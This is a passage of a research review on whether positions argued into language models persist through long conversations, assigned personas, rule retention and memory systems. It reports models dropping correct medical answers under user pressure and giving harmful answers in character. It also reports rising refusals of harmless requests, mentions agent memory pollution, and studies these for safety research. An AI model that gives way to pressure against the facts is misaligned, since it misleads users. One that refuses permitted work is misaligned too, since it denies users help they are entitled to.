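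The user also never stopped objecting, so a model that held the wrong answer for the last six rounds was under the same pressure in all six. Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows how an answer behaves while the user keeps pushing, but it doesn't show whether the correct answer would return if the user changed the subject. A follow-up could use copies of the conversation to stop the objections at round five, insert unrelated questions and then ask the original question again.

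On average, the first change came between the fourth and sixth rounds, depending on the message, so an experiment that stopped after one or two objections would have missed most of the changes. Geng and colleagues instead found that stated positions move early, perhaps because their models exchanged arguments while Zhu and colleagues' user only repeated an objection. The questions also differ, since a model can work out the correct answer to a medical question again from the case, which may help it return to that answer, while a moral question may give it less to return to.

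The ten-round test used only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Jeong and colleagues tested three small models, and they acknowledge that newer frontier models may respond differently. Newer models do not necessarily give way less, however. Zhu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus, both from 2026, with a single round of objections. When the message said that three physicians unanimously disagreed, without naming another answer, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer in 10 per cent of cases, Qwen3.7-plus in 28 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent. When the message cited only one physician, each model did so in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

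The most effective persuasion in the study was a plausible medical justification for a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write one for each wrong option and presented it as the view of a clinician who disagreed. GPT-4o switched from the correct answer to the wrong one in 31 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent when the clinician gave the same answer without a justification. In Coppock's experiments on people, messages that relied on information kept more of their effect than messages that only changed the emphasis. If models behave similarly, changes produced by these invented justifications should outlast those produced by plain disagreement, but Zhu and colleagues measured the changes only in the next reply.

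## Whether long sessions pull a model back to its default values

The eight unrelated questions in Jeong and colleagues' experiment make a short conversation. Other researchers have followed models for 50 or 100 turns, and in most of their tests the models moved back towards the way they behave without special instructions. Hardly any of these experiments involved persuasion, so how well they show that persuasion wears off in a long session depends on which influence was fading in each one.

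### Instructions, arguments and commitments

A developer or user can set a value with an instruction at the start, such as "answer as someone who cares deeply about other people", without giving a reason for it. Shifting a value by argument usually takes several rounds and leaves the user's reasons and the model's concessions in the context. A user can also ask a model to keep a commitment, such as answering every question in exactly three bullet points. A commitment may have nothing to do with values, and a model can break it while still being able to repeat it word for word.

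All three could lose influence as a conversation gets longer, but not necessarily at the same speed. The long-session studies measure instructions and commitments, not positions that a user argued the model into, so they are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

### A value set in the first turn

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested an instruction about a value. They score how strongly a text supports a value from −10 (strong opposition) to +10 (strong support), with 0 as neutral. Several models' direct ratings of the same texts varied widely, so they use rankings instead. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, ranks each reply among five texts whose scores they had already estimated, and does this three times with different texts. A reply that usually ranks between a text at 2 and a text at 6 gets a score between those two.

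For the long test, Kim and colleagues used benevolence, which here means concern for the people one is close to. They told the model, in the first turn only, to answer as a person who strongly values benevolence (+2) or strongly rejects it (−2). These numbers are the strength of the instruction, not scores on the 20-point scale. The model then answered 100 questions from a values questionnaire in random order. They ran this 50 times for each instruction on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and averaged the scores in blocks of 20 turns.

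Both instructions lost influence. The average score drifted down towards neutral under +2 and up under −2, slightly faster under −2. Kim and colleagues plot the scores as curves without giving the numbers, so an exact persistence ratio is not available.

Neutral and default are different things. A model with no instruction may well favour benevolence, in which case its default score is above 0. The decay formula for attitudes in people can describe this if the default, D, takes the place of the floor:

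score after *t* turns = D + (S − D)e^(−λt)

S is the score just after the instruction. Suppose the default D is 2, the two instructions produce scores of 6 and −6, and the distance from the default halves every 20 turns. The scores are then 4 and −2 after 20 turns, and 3 and 0 after 40. The negative score has moved six points and the positive score has moved three, although both instructions faded at the same proportional rate. The slightly faster drift from −2 could therefore be explained entirely by a default a little above neutral.

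To find D, the researchers would have to ask the same 100 questions without the instruction, and they do not describe doing so. In a separate test of single questions, default scores were close to neutral when a question had little to do with the value. If many of the 100 questions had little to do with benevolence, neutral may be the default for that questionnaire.

### Assigned personalities over 100 rounds

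In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without an instruction to play a character. The instruction was a system prompt that assigned one of eight fictional characters, including the conceited hunter Gaston and the spaceship computer HAL 9000.

Each model then went through dialogues of just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of conversations in a large collection of real chats. Half the dialogues were interviews with the character, with questions such as "Can you tell me a little about yourself?" The other half consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

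The researchers tested the models at ten evenly spaced points in each dialogue. They asked each test question in a separate copy of the conversation up to that point, so no test answer stayed in the dialogue. The longest dialogues were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and all fitted within the context window. The character description was in the context throughout, so any loss of character was decay and not a reset.

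One set of questions measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the model's trait scores with those the character should have and with those of the same model without a character. As the dialogues went on, the scores moved away from the character's expected scores and closer to those of the model without a character, especially with ordinary requests.

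They report most sizes in charts, but they give a number for a related measure. They compared replies from models with and without a character, using software that finds combinations of words typical of one set of texts and not another. For example, Gaston's replies included "Magnificent", while the model without a character used phrases such as "As an AI". By the end of the dialogues, the software found 41 per cent fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 46). Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost a measurable amount.

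How long the model stayed in character depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. With ordinary requests, its replies were measurably less in character by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the decline became clear only in the final rounds. The difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, so length alone cannot explain it.

One of the other tests comes closer to measuring values than a test of personality traits does. At the start, models playing a character were more willing to answer harmful requests than models without one. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered in character when asked how to hurt someone, but refused after 102 interview rounds. Across the models, refusals of harmful requests rose towards the level of the model without a character.

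Two other results complicate the idea that the models were returning to their defaults. In the interviews, models with a character refused more harmless requests than the model without one from the start, and these refusals also increased over time. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, ended up refusing to help stage a massacre for a television show. The other result comes from a test of precise instructions, such as using at least four different conjunctions. In the ordinary-request dialogues, the gap on this test closed partly because the model without a character got worse.

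### Earlier work on models talking to each other

Researchers had already seen instructions lose their effect in much shorter conversations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two chatbots instructions and let them talk to each other. Popular models at the time, including LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that this design can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the influence of the other model. Their own dialogues avoid this problem by using the same list of user messages for every model.

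Simulated debates have the same weakness, but they show more directly where the models end up. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), researchers had models play Republicans and Democrats debating divisive American topics. The debaters generally conformed to the social biases of the underlying model, even when those biases conflicted with their assigned identities. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to change their biases and examined the effect on the debaters' behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this tests whether the model's own leanings determine where a debate goes.

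Models that debate each other may also end up with stronger versions of their original biases instead of returning to their baseline. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) lists several studies suggesting that interaction between models can amplify the social biases of the individual models. It also describes how tendencies such as agreeing with the majority can turn a bias into a norm for the whole group.

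### Keeping to a rule

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models keep commitments during a conversation. Despite the title, most of the tests don't involve beliefs or values. Each conversation begins with a lasting rule, which may set a format, a number or fact to remember, a character to play, or a condition, such as never recommending a product that costs more than $50. The next requests are related but don't mention the rule, and a later one tests whether the model still follows it.

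Their main score, "strict joint retention", is the percentage of test replies that both follow the rule and carry out the current request. A reply in exactly three bullet points that answers the question badly counts as a failure. The score can therefore fall because the model stops following the rule, handles the request worse, or both.

| Length of the conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
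|---|---|---|---|
| 12 turns | 54.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| 20 turns | 47.5% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| 30 turns | 40.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| 50 turns | 32.5% | 82.5% | 95.0% |

Zhu and Yuan describe these as results on 40 scenarios, but neither 96 per cent nor 54 per cent of 40 is a whole number. The figures for turn 12 match those from their main benchmark, so they probably come from a different set of runs. The comparison is sounder from turn 20 onwards, where GPT-5.4 fell from 37 successes in 40 to 33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 19 to 13. GPT-5.4's net loss of four scenarios could easily be chance, although the steady decline in both models makes that less likely.

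A second test suggests that the rules lost little influence. Zhu and Yuan tested six models, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, on twelve scenarios with number, format or conditional rules, and checked only whether the reply followed the rule. Across the six models, 94.4 per cent of replies did so at turn 12, 95.8 per cent at turn 30 and 90.3 per cent at turn 50. GPT-5.4 followed the rule in 11 of 12 scenarios at both turn 12 and turn 50.

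Models often broke a rule they could still state. After each failure in the main benchmark, Zhu and Yuan asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to list its instructions. It gave the rule correctly in 70 of 79 failures. At turn 50 of the second test, the models could restate every number rule but broke about a fifth of them. All of these failures came in tasks where the model had to count something in its own reply, and models can miscount in a conversation of any length.

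When a model did drop a rule, it sometimes seemed to return to its usual manner. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to write as a formal Victorian correspondent, did so for eight turns, then abandoned the style in a single reply after the user sent an emotionally charged message. The message seems to have triggered the change, because if the rule had been gradually losing influence, an occasional contraction or modern phrase would probably have appeared first.

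The paper's figures should be read with some caution. For example, GPT-5.4-mini has an overall score of 98.4 per cent, but its scores on the five types of rule average only 89 per cent.

### Sessions that move a model away from its default

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that some conversations move a model away from its default behavior even when it has no special instructions. This would be unexpected if long sessions pulled models back to their defaults. They recorded the internal activity of three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while each played hundreds of characters and while it behaved as its usual assistant. The difference between the two average patterns gives a scale for measuring how closely the activity behind any reply resembles that of the usual assistant.

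They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt. When helping with coding and writing, they stayed close to their usual assistant character. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three moved well away from it.

Whether a model returned to its default position depended on what the user asked next. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the scale. They conclude that a model's position depends more on that message than on its previous position. The two influences are hard to separate completely, because each message also responds to the conversation so far.

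In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal insider-trading information. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from its usual character, and requests for explanations, such as how an amateur trader should do research, moved it back. After enough requests for explanations, Qwen returned to its usual range without intervention from the researchers. It had consistently given unethical information earlier, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

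In another conversation, the user insisted that Qwen was conscious and rejected its cautious answers. Qwen moved away from its usual character and did not return, even after the user mentioned that their relatives were worried about them. Both examples are single conversations with a model that is far from the most capable available. In addition, the scale measures resemblance to a character, so a model could return to its usual range without changing its stated view on zoos.

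### Return to the default or weakening of the instruction

An instructed model could end up closer to its default in two ways. The instruction may lose influence, leaving the model to answer as it would have without it. Or something may draw the model back to its default regardless of what moved it away, as the settled-dispositions model predicts for people. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a version of the second explanation, in which training defines the assistant character only loosely, and the character converges on whatever behaviour training reinforced most when no human takes part in the conversation.

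The two explanations predict different results when the conversation alone would change the model's answers. In a hypothetical extension of the zoo example, 100 turns of emotional conversation raise the model's rating from 30 to 45 without any instruction. The researcher then repeats the conversation with an instruction at the start to oppose zoos.

| Text before the probe | Average rating |
|---|---|
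| None | 30 |
| 100 emotional turns, no instruction | 45 |
| Instruction only | 80 |
| Instruction, then the same 100 turns | Close to 45 if the instruction has weakened; close to 30 if the model returns to its default |

The existing evidence favours weakening. In *Persistent Personas?*, the characters became more like the same model when it had a similar dialogue with no character, as we would expect from weakening. ValueFlow's curves fit both explanations, because Kim and colleagues did not measure the default. In the debate simulations, a model's own leanings affected where it ended up, but this would happen under either explanation. Lu and colleagues' results count against a general pull towards the default, since the models did not return to it during the therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

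When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully recovered in 53 per cent of cases and the other models in 67 to 100 per cent. If repeating an instruction makes it work again, the original had probably lost influence, although a single failure might also have been a one-off mistake.

A weakening instruction does not by itself explain why ordinary requests erased the characters much sooner than interviews of the same length. Models write travel plans and recipes as assistants in training, so these requests may also call up the usual assistant character directly, as the trading explanations did with Qwen. If so, the default returns when recent turns resemble ordinary assistant work, and a long conversation about something else could move the model toward a different character.

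This would mean that if a user has argued a model into opposing zoos, the change is most likely to fade once the conversation turns to spreadsheets and train times. It might still last longer than an assigned character does, because ten rounds of argument leave much more text in the context than a paragraph of instructions. But the interviews left dozens of in-character replies in the context, and the characters still faded. A direct test would follow the ten rounds of argument with 100 ordinary requests and measure the model's zoo rating along the way.

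## Why a shift fades or holds within a session

After arguing a model into opposing zoos, a user might ask it about recipes and train times, argue the other side, or keep talking until the software drops the oldest turns. Whether the model still opposes zoos depends on what was sustaining that position. Researchers have described several mechanisms that could weaken or sustain a shift within a session, and more than one may operate at once. Most of the evidence comes from factual questions, assigned characters and refusals rather than moral or political positions.

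### Dilution and recency

An argument can stay in the context and still lose influence as other text follows it. Current language models use attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a share of the influence on the next one. The shares in each calculation add up to 1, so unrelated turns take some of the share the argument had.

How much they take depends on how relevant each token is to the question. Suppose the zoo argument is 2,000 tokens long, and each of its tokens gets *r* times the share of an unrelated token when the model answers the zoo question:

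argument's share = 2,000*r* / (2,000*r* + number of unrelated tokens)

After 8,000 unrelated tokens, the argument's share is 20 per cent if *r* is 1 and 83 per cent if *r* is 20. After 98,000, the shares are 2 and 29 per cent. A real model makes many of these calculations at once, so a share does not translate directly into a rating. But these differences may explain why most changes of position lasted through eight short questions in Jeong and colleagues' experiment, while assigned characters faded over 100 rounds of ordinary requests.

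The position of text in the context matters as well as its quantity, and models often use the beginning and end more than the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) links the advantage of recent text to training data, where the information needed is often a short distance back. It links the advantage of early text largely to the design of models that process text strictly in order. In one experiment, a model of this kind trained to recall lists was nearly perfect on the first items. T5, which processes its whole input in both directions, showed no advantage for early items.

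The evidence is mixed on whether recent text always has more influence, which would make an argument fade steadily as newer turns pushed it back. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models choosing between conflicting sources generally did better when the most up-to-date source came later in the prompt, although Gemma models did well in either order. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), the newer Gemma 4 favoured earlier positions, and the size of this preference varied more than fivefold between test conditions.

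The order of arguments can affect a model's decision even when neither the first nor the last position has a general advantage. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used models as judges in legal disputes, with other models arguing for the two parties. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. Random variation cannot explain this, because almost all the judges varied much less when they decided the same disputes without arguments. A consistent preference for the first or second party did not fully explain it either.

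These experiments changed the order of competing texts but did not put unrelated turns between an argument and a question. They show that a model's answer depends on where an argument appears, but they do not measure how fast the argument loses influence as a conversation continues.

### Accumulating evidence

Another approach treats the conversation as evidence that the model adds up. It uses the log-odds of a position, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model picks that position. Log-odds are 0 when *p* is 50 per cent, negative below that and positive above it. In Bayesian reasoning, new evidence adds to the log-odds an amount that reflects how strongly it favours the position.

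Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this on assigned personalities. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample exchanges. In each, a question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the sample reply fitted a trait such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way, and fitted this equation:

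log-odds after *N* examples = b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the starting value, γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence, and α (alpha) slows its growth. If each example counted in full, the log-odds would rise in proportion to *N*. Earlier studies had found that models gain less from each additional example, and α accounts for this. The full equation has another term for steering, in which researchers alter the model's internal activity directly. Without steering, that term is zero. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite signs, but this is the form of the final one.)

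Suppose each argument against zoos counts as one piece of evidence, the starting value is −2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The gain is then the square root of the number of arguments.

| Arguments | Log-odds | Probability of the new position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 2 | 88% |
| 25 | 3 | 95% |

The first argument raises the probability by 15 points and the tenth by 3. A model that started at log-odds of −4, or about 2 per cent, would need 16 arguments to reach 50 per cent, instead of the 4 needed from −2. With square-root growth, a starting position twice as strong takes four times as many arguments to overcome.

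On personality data that Bigelow and colleagues left out of the fitting, the correlation between the equation's predicted probabilities and the measured ones was 0.98. However, their examples showed the model how to answer without giving reasons for a position. Applying the equation to arguments assumes that arguments affect the model as examples do, and that all arguments are equally strong.

Experiments with real persuasion show broadly the same pattern. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), nine models faced three turns of persuasion on knowledge and safety questions. The first turn usually had the largest effect, but later turns still mattered. After three misleading turns on a set of difficult knowledge questions, GPT-4o, the most resistant model, kept its correct answer in only 27 per cent of cases. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that in long discussions between people and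 models, both sides changed position less and less often, and most positions were fixed from turn 21 onwards.

Geng and colleagues found that shifts on some topics became more common as models read more about them, but on progressive topics a shift usually appeared early in the reading or not at all.

Unrelated turns don't affect the result of this equation, because *N* counts only the evidence. A model that reaches 88 per cent after 16 arguments would stay there through twenty or two thousand turns about recipes. Accumulating evidence can explain why a shift builds up and holds, but it cannot by itself explain why one decays.

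The equation could account for decay in two ways. Dilution might reduce γ as unrelated text accumulates, or the unrelated turns might themselves be evidence. In Bigelow and colleagues' derivation, an example that doesn't fit a personality counts against it, so each recipe written in the usual assistant style might slightly favour the usual assistant. The second possibility would also help explain why assigned characters faded faster during ordinary requests than during interviews. Bigelow and colleagues did not test that possibility, since all their examples favoured the same side.

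The derivation also implies that if *F* arguments favour the new position and *A* oppose it, the gain becomes γ(F − A)/(F + A)^α. After 16 arguments against zoos, 4 arguments in their defence would lower the probability from 88 to 66 per cent, 9 would lower it to 35 per cent, and 16 would return it to 12 per cent. The formula gives the same result whichever side comes first, but the legal experiment suggests that order matters in real models.

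### Consistency with the model's own words

A model may also stay consistent with the concessions it made during the argument, even if the user's reasons have lost much of their influence.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured how well a model's behaviour in one turn predicts its behaviour in the next. They ran 20-turn conversations with three open models and recorded whether each reply contained a particular behaviour, such as a refusal, a false answer or sycophancy. Their measure adds two probabilities:

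carry-over score = P(behaviour now, if present last turn) + P(no behaviour now, if absent last turn)

A score of 1 means the previous turn makes no difference, and a score of 2 means the model always repeats itself. The average was 1.31, with the highest score for refusals (nearly 1.6) and the lowest for false answers (about 1.1). In one set of risky requests, the models refused 90 per cent of the time after refusing in the previous turn and 33 per cent of the time after answering.

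If each reply depended only on the one before, the 57-point gap after one turn would shrink to 32 points after two turns and 6 after five. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also had some influence, so the gap would shrink more slowly. A position held by habit alone would still tend to fade unless the model kept restating it.

Some of the carry-over may come from the questions. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, so a model might refuse two in a row because both are dangerous, whatever it said before. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after different previous replies, the carry-over was weaker but still present. The probabilities they report give an average score of about 1.10, which is only roughly comparable with 1.31 because this test used one model and a smaller selection of questions.

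When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring turns were unrelated, most of the carry-over disappeared. This suggests that a change of subject can interrupt carry-over, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which would lower the measured carry-over even if history had no influence. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the conversation returns to the original subject, as it does in a test with filler turns.

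Simhi and colleagues also looked for a trace of past behaviour inside the models. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity when the behaviour was present and when it was absent. Behaviours whose two averages were further apart tended to persist more (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched between showing a behaviour and not showing it, its activity moved on average only about three quarters of the way from one average to the other. A model that has just changed its answer might therefore be slightly easier to move back than one that gave the new answer all along, although they did not test this.

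#### Hiding the model's own answer

Hiding a model's earlier answer is a more direct test. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then sent a second request containing advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. This request either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

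| Condition | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Advice opposing the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The model never changed its answer when it could see that answer and had no informative advice. This effect depended on the answer being the model's own, since the same visible answer made no difference when it was labeled as another model's (last row).

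Simple copying does not explain the result. In an easy task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed its answer in 74.5 per cent of cases when shown the wrong one and in 8.8 per cent when shown its original, so it was still processing the question. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept a visible answer more often than a hidden one.

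If stated values work the same way, a concession could sustain a shift while it stays in the conversation, and deleting it could let the shift fade. But a question about a city's latitude has a correct answer, and the model gave only one short reply before it received the advice. After a long argument, the context contains both the model's original position and its concession, and nobody has shown which has more influence.

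*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows, using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did.

### Levelling off at an equilibrium

A shift could also fade part of the way and then stop. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that long conversations pull models away from their instructions only up to a point. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, their standard for keeping to the task. They call the difference divergence, *D*, and describe its course as follows:

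D(next turn) = D + g(D) + η − δ

Here *g* is the systematic change at the current level of divergence, η (eta) is random variation, and δ (delta) is the effect of any reminder. The level where the divergence settles was estimated by fitting a straight line, change = a + b*D*, to the changes between turns. This equilibrium is *D* = −a/b, where the change is zero.

In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user asked for increasingly informal writing, such as a personal anecdote. In the reminder condition, the researchers restated the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

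| Model | Slope *b* without reminders | Equilibrium without reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for GPT-4.1 and the smaller Llama model but raised it slightly for the larger one. In a second test, models played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight. Reminders there reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in all three models, and another model rated the replies as better aligned with the goal.

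Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as evidence of a force that pulls the model back when it has drifted too far. But random variation around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1, since an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. The slopes without reminders were close to −1 or more negative, and each fit used only seven changes, from eight turns. The data are good evidence that divergence stayed within a range, but not that anything pulled it back.

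They measure departure from a task and leave value drift to future work. If a shift in a stated value followed the equation with a slope between −1 and 0, it would decay to a floor, like the shifts in people described earlier. With a slope of −0.1 and an equilibrium of 20 points, a shift of 35 points would shrink to about 25 after ten turns and 22 after twenty.

A model can also settle just by answering the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a multiple-choice question many times, with every previous answer in the context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers first inserted into the context five answers that the model had given to the question in separate requests.

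Their tentative explanation is that the list of past answers gives the model information about how divided it is between the options. A model that nearly always picks A soon has a list full of As, and a model divided between A and C has a mixture. This is a form of consistency with the model's own words, so a researcher who leaves repeated probes in a conversation may find that a stated value moves for the first few probes and then holds steady, even if no one is arguing about it.

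### Truncation

An application that drops the oldest turns to make room for new ones may remove a long argument a few turns at a time, so the reset may be gradual.

In the square-root example, the probability of the new position is 88 per cent with 16 arguments in the context. It would fall to 73 per cent after the application dropped the oldest 7, to 50 per cent with 4 left, and to 12 per cent with none. The first twelve deletions would lower the probability by 38 points, and so would the last four. Truncation would therefore produce a decline that starts slowly and then steepens, the reverse of exponential decay, and a researcher who probed often enough could use the shape to tell them apart.

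Some text that supports the shift may survive the longest. If the application removes the oldest turns first, the model's final concession goes after the arguments that led to it. For as long as it remains, consistency could hold the position in place without any of the original reasons. (Software that summarises old turns instead of dropping them raises further problems.)

Dropping old text may do little visible harm to ordinary conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange. Answer quality often stayed about the same with roughly an eighth of the context, partly because 36.4 per cent of users' later messages made sense on their own. They also found that errors and habits of style in a model's earlier replies can spread to later ones. A developer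 might reasonably drop old text for these reasons, but the study did not measure whether doing so changed the model's positions.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table gives the prediction of each mechanism acting alone.

| Mechanism | Filler turns | Counter-arguments | Deleting the persuading text | Deleting the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution and recency | Gradual decay | Strong effect if recent text has more influence | Shift mostly disappears | Little change |
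| Accumulating evidence | No change | An equal number of equally strong arguments cancels the shift | Return to baseline | No change if only arguments count as evidence |
| Consistency with its own words | Shift holds while the concession is still influential | Weaker effect while the concession is visible | Much of the shift remains | Shift shrinks |
| Equilibrium | Decay to a stable level | A temporary or lasting change of level | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
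| Truncation | No change until the window fills, then a fall | Later arguments outlast earlier ones | Return to baseline | Depends on what else remains |

The effect of filler turns has the most evidence, from the eight-question test and the long dialogues with assigned characters. If unrelated turns give the model no new evidence, then accumulating evidence during the conversation cannot fully explain why the characters faded gradually. No experiment has followed an argued-for position through a conversation of 100 turns.

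The evidence on deleting a model's own replies comes mainly from Kumaran and colleagues' work on factual questions, where the deletion made the model's answers much easier to change. Deleting the user's arguments but keeping the model's concessions would separate the effect of the arguments from the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has said, but published tests of this are hard to find. A researcher could test this with four copies of a conversation in which the model was persuaded: one intact, one without the arguments, one without the concessions and one without either.

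Counter-arguments can change a model's position. *MillStone* (2025) gave models several arguments on a controversial issue, and in some conditions a single argument contradicted the rest. For eight of the nine models, that single argument moved the model's stance by more than 50 per cent on at least one issue. In one case, an argument for the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, cut opposition to it to 6.7 per cent. An equation that counts all arguments equally would not predict such a large effect from one argument against several.

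*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that opposing arguments reversed a model's answer on some political questions but not on others, including pornography and the teaching of religion in schools. Kumaran and colleagues found that advice against a model's first answer lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice had about the right effect. This overreaction would make a persuaded model easier to argue back to its original answer, but the same experiment found that a model was much harder to persuade when it could see its own answer.

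None of these experiments persuaded a model and then tried to return it to its original position with equally strong arguments, and no direct test seems to exist. Such a test would count the arguments needed in each direction. In the worked example, 16 arguments move the model from 12 to 88 per cent, and 16 opposing arguments should move it back. If fewer are enough, recent text or the model's default is probably helping the return. If more are needed, the model's own concessions are probably holding the new position in place, and deleting them from a copy of the conversation should reduce the number needed.

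## How a shift can pass into later sessions through memory and summaries

A new conversation normally starts without the text that shifted the model, but software can put some of that text back. Many assistants and agents store notes from one session and add them to the next, and in long sessions they replace old turns with summaries. How much of a shift persists then depends on which words the software keeps.

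### What each channel keeps

A stored user memory is a short statement about the user, such as "is vegetarian". *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical memory system into three steps. A model extracts these statements from a conversation, software retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and it then inserts them into the new context.

Agents also write notes and files for themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that run continuously, keeps a file of long-term knowledge and loads it into the system prompt when a session starts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that the agent may update the file on its own or at the user's request. In some configurations, a model also decides before each compaction whether to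 add anything from the session to the file.

When software retrieves old conversations, it searches stored transcripts for passages related to the new question and adds them to the request in their original wording.

Compaction happens within a single session, and the agent pauses while a model writes the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems often compact well before the context window is full.

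| Channel | Who selects the text | What might remain of the zoo argument | What tends to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored user memories | A model, or the user on request | "Thinks zoos are wrong" | The reasons and the model's replies |
| An agent's own notes | The agent, sometimes on request | "Zoos are wrong, so don't suggest them" | Where the claim came from and how certain it was |
| Retrieval | Search software | One of the user's arguments, word for word | The rest of the exchange, including later retractions |
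| Compaction | The model that writes the summary | "Agreed that captivity harms animals" | Details, conditions and who made each point |

The first note records the user's opinion, not the model's. If the model has changed its position, the next session may receive only the fact that the user holds that view, and the model may or may not agree.

### How current assistants store memory

OpenAI has changed the design of ChatGPT's memory twice. It introduced saved memories in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so a saved memory carried no record of which chat it came from, and it remained if the user deleted that chat.

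In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats without being prompted. The 2026 version combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources for a reply. ChatGPT selects what is relevant and does not keep every detail. A "Sources" display can show the user which chat or file contributed to a reply, although OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. The model may not receive this source information with the memory.

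It also matters whether the stored text includes the model's replies. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that ChatGPT's memory of past chats left them out, which made bad context less likely to carry over. Under that design, a later chat could include a user's arguments against zoos but not the model's concession. His observation predates the 2026 system.

Anthropic's Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to memory during the chat. Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out tasks, uses the same memory, so a view a user expresses in a chat could influence a task. Anthropic says each project has its own memory, which limits where a note can have an effect.

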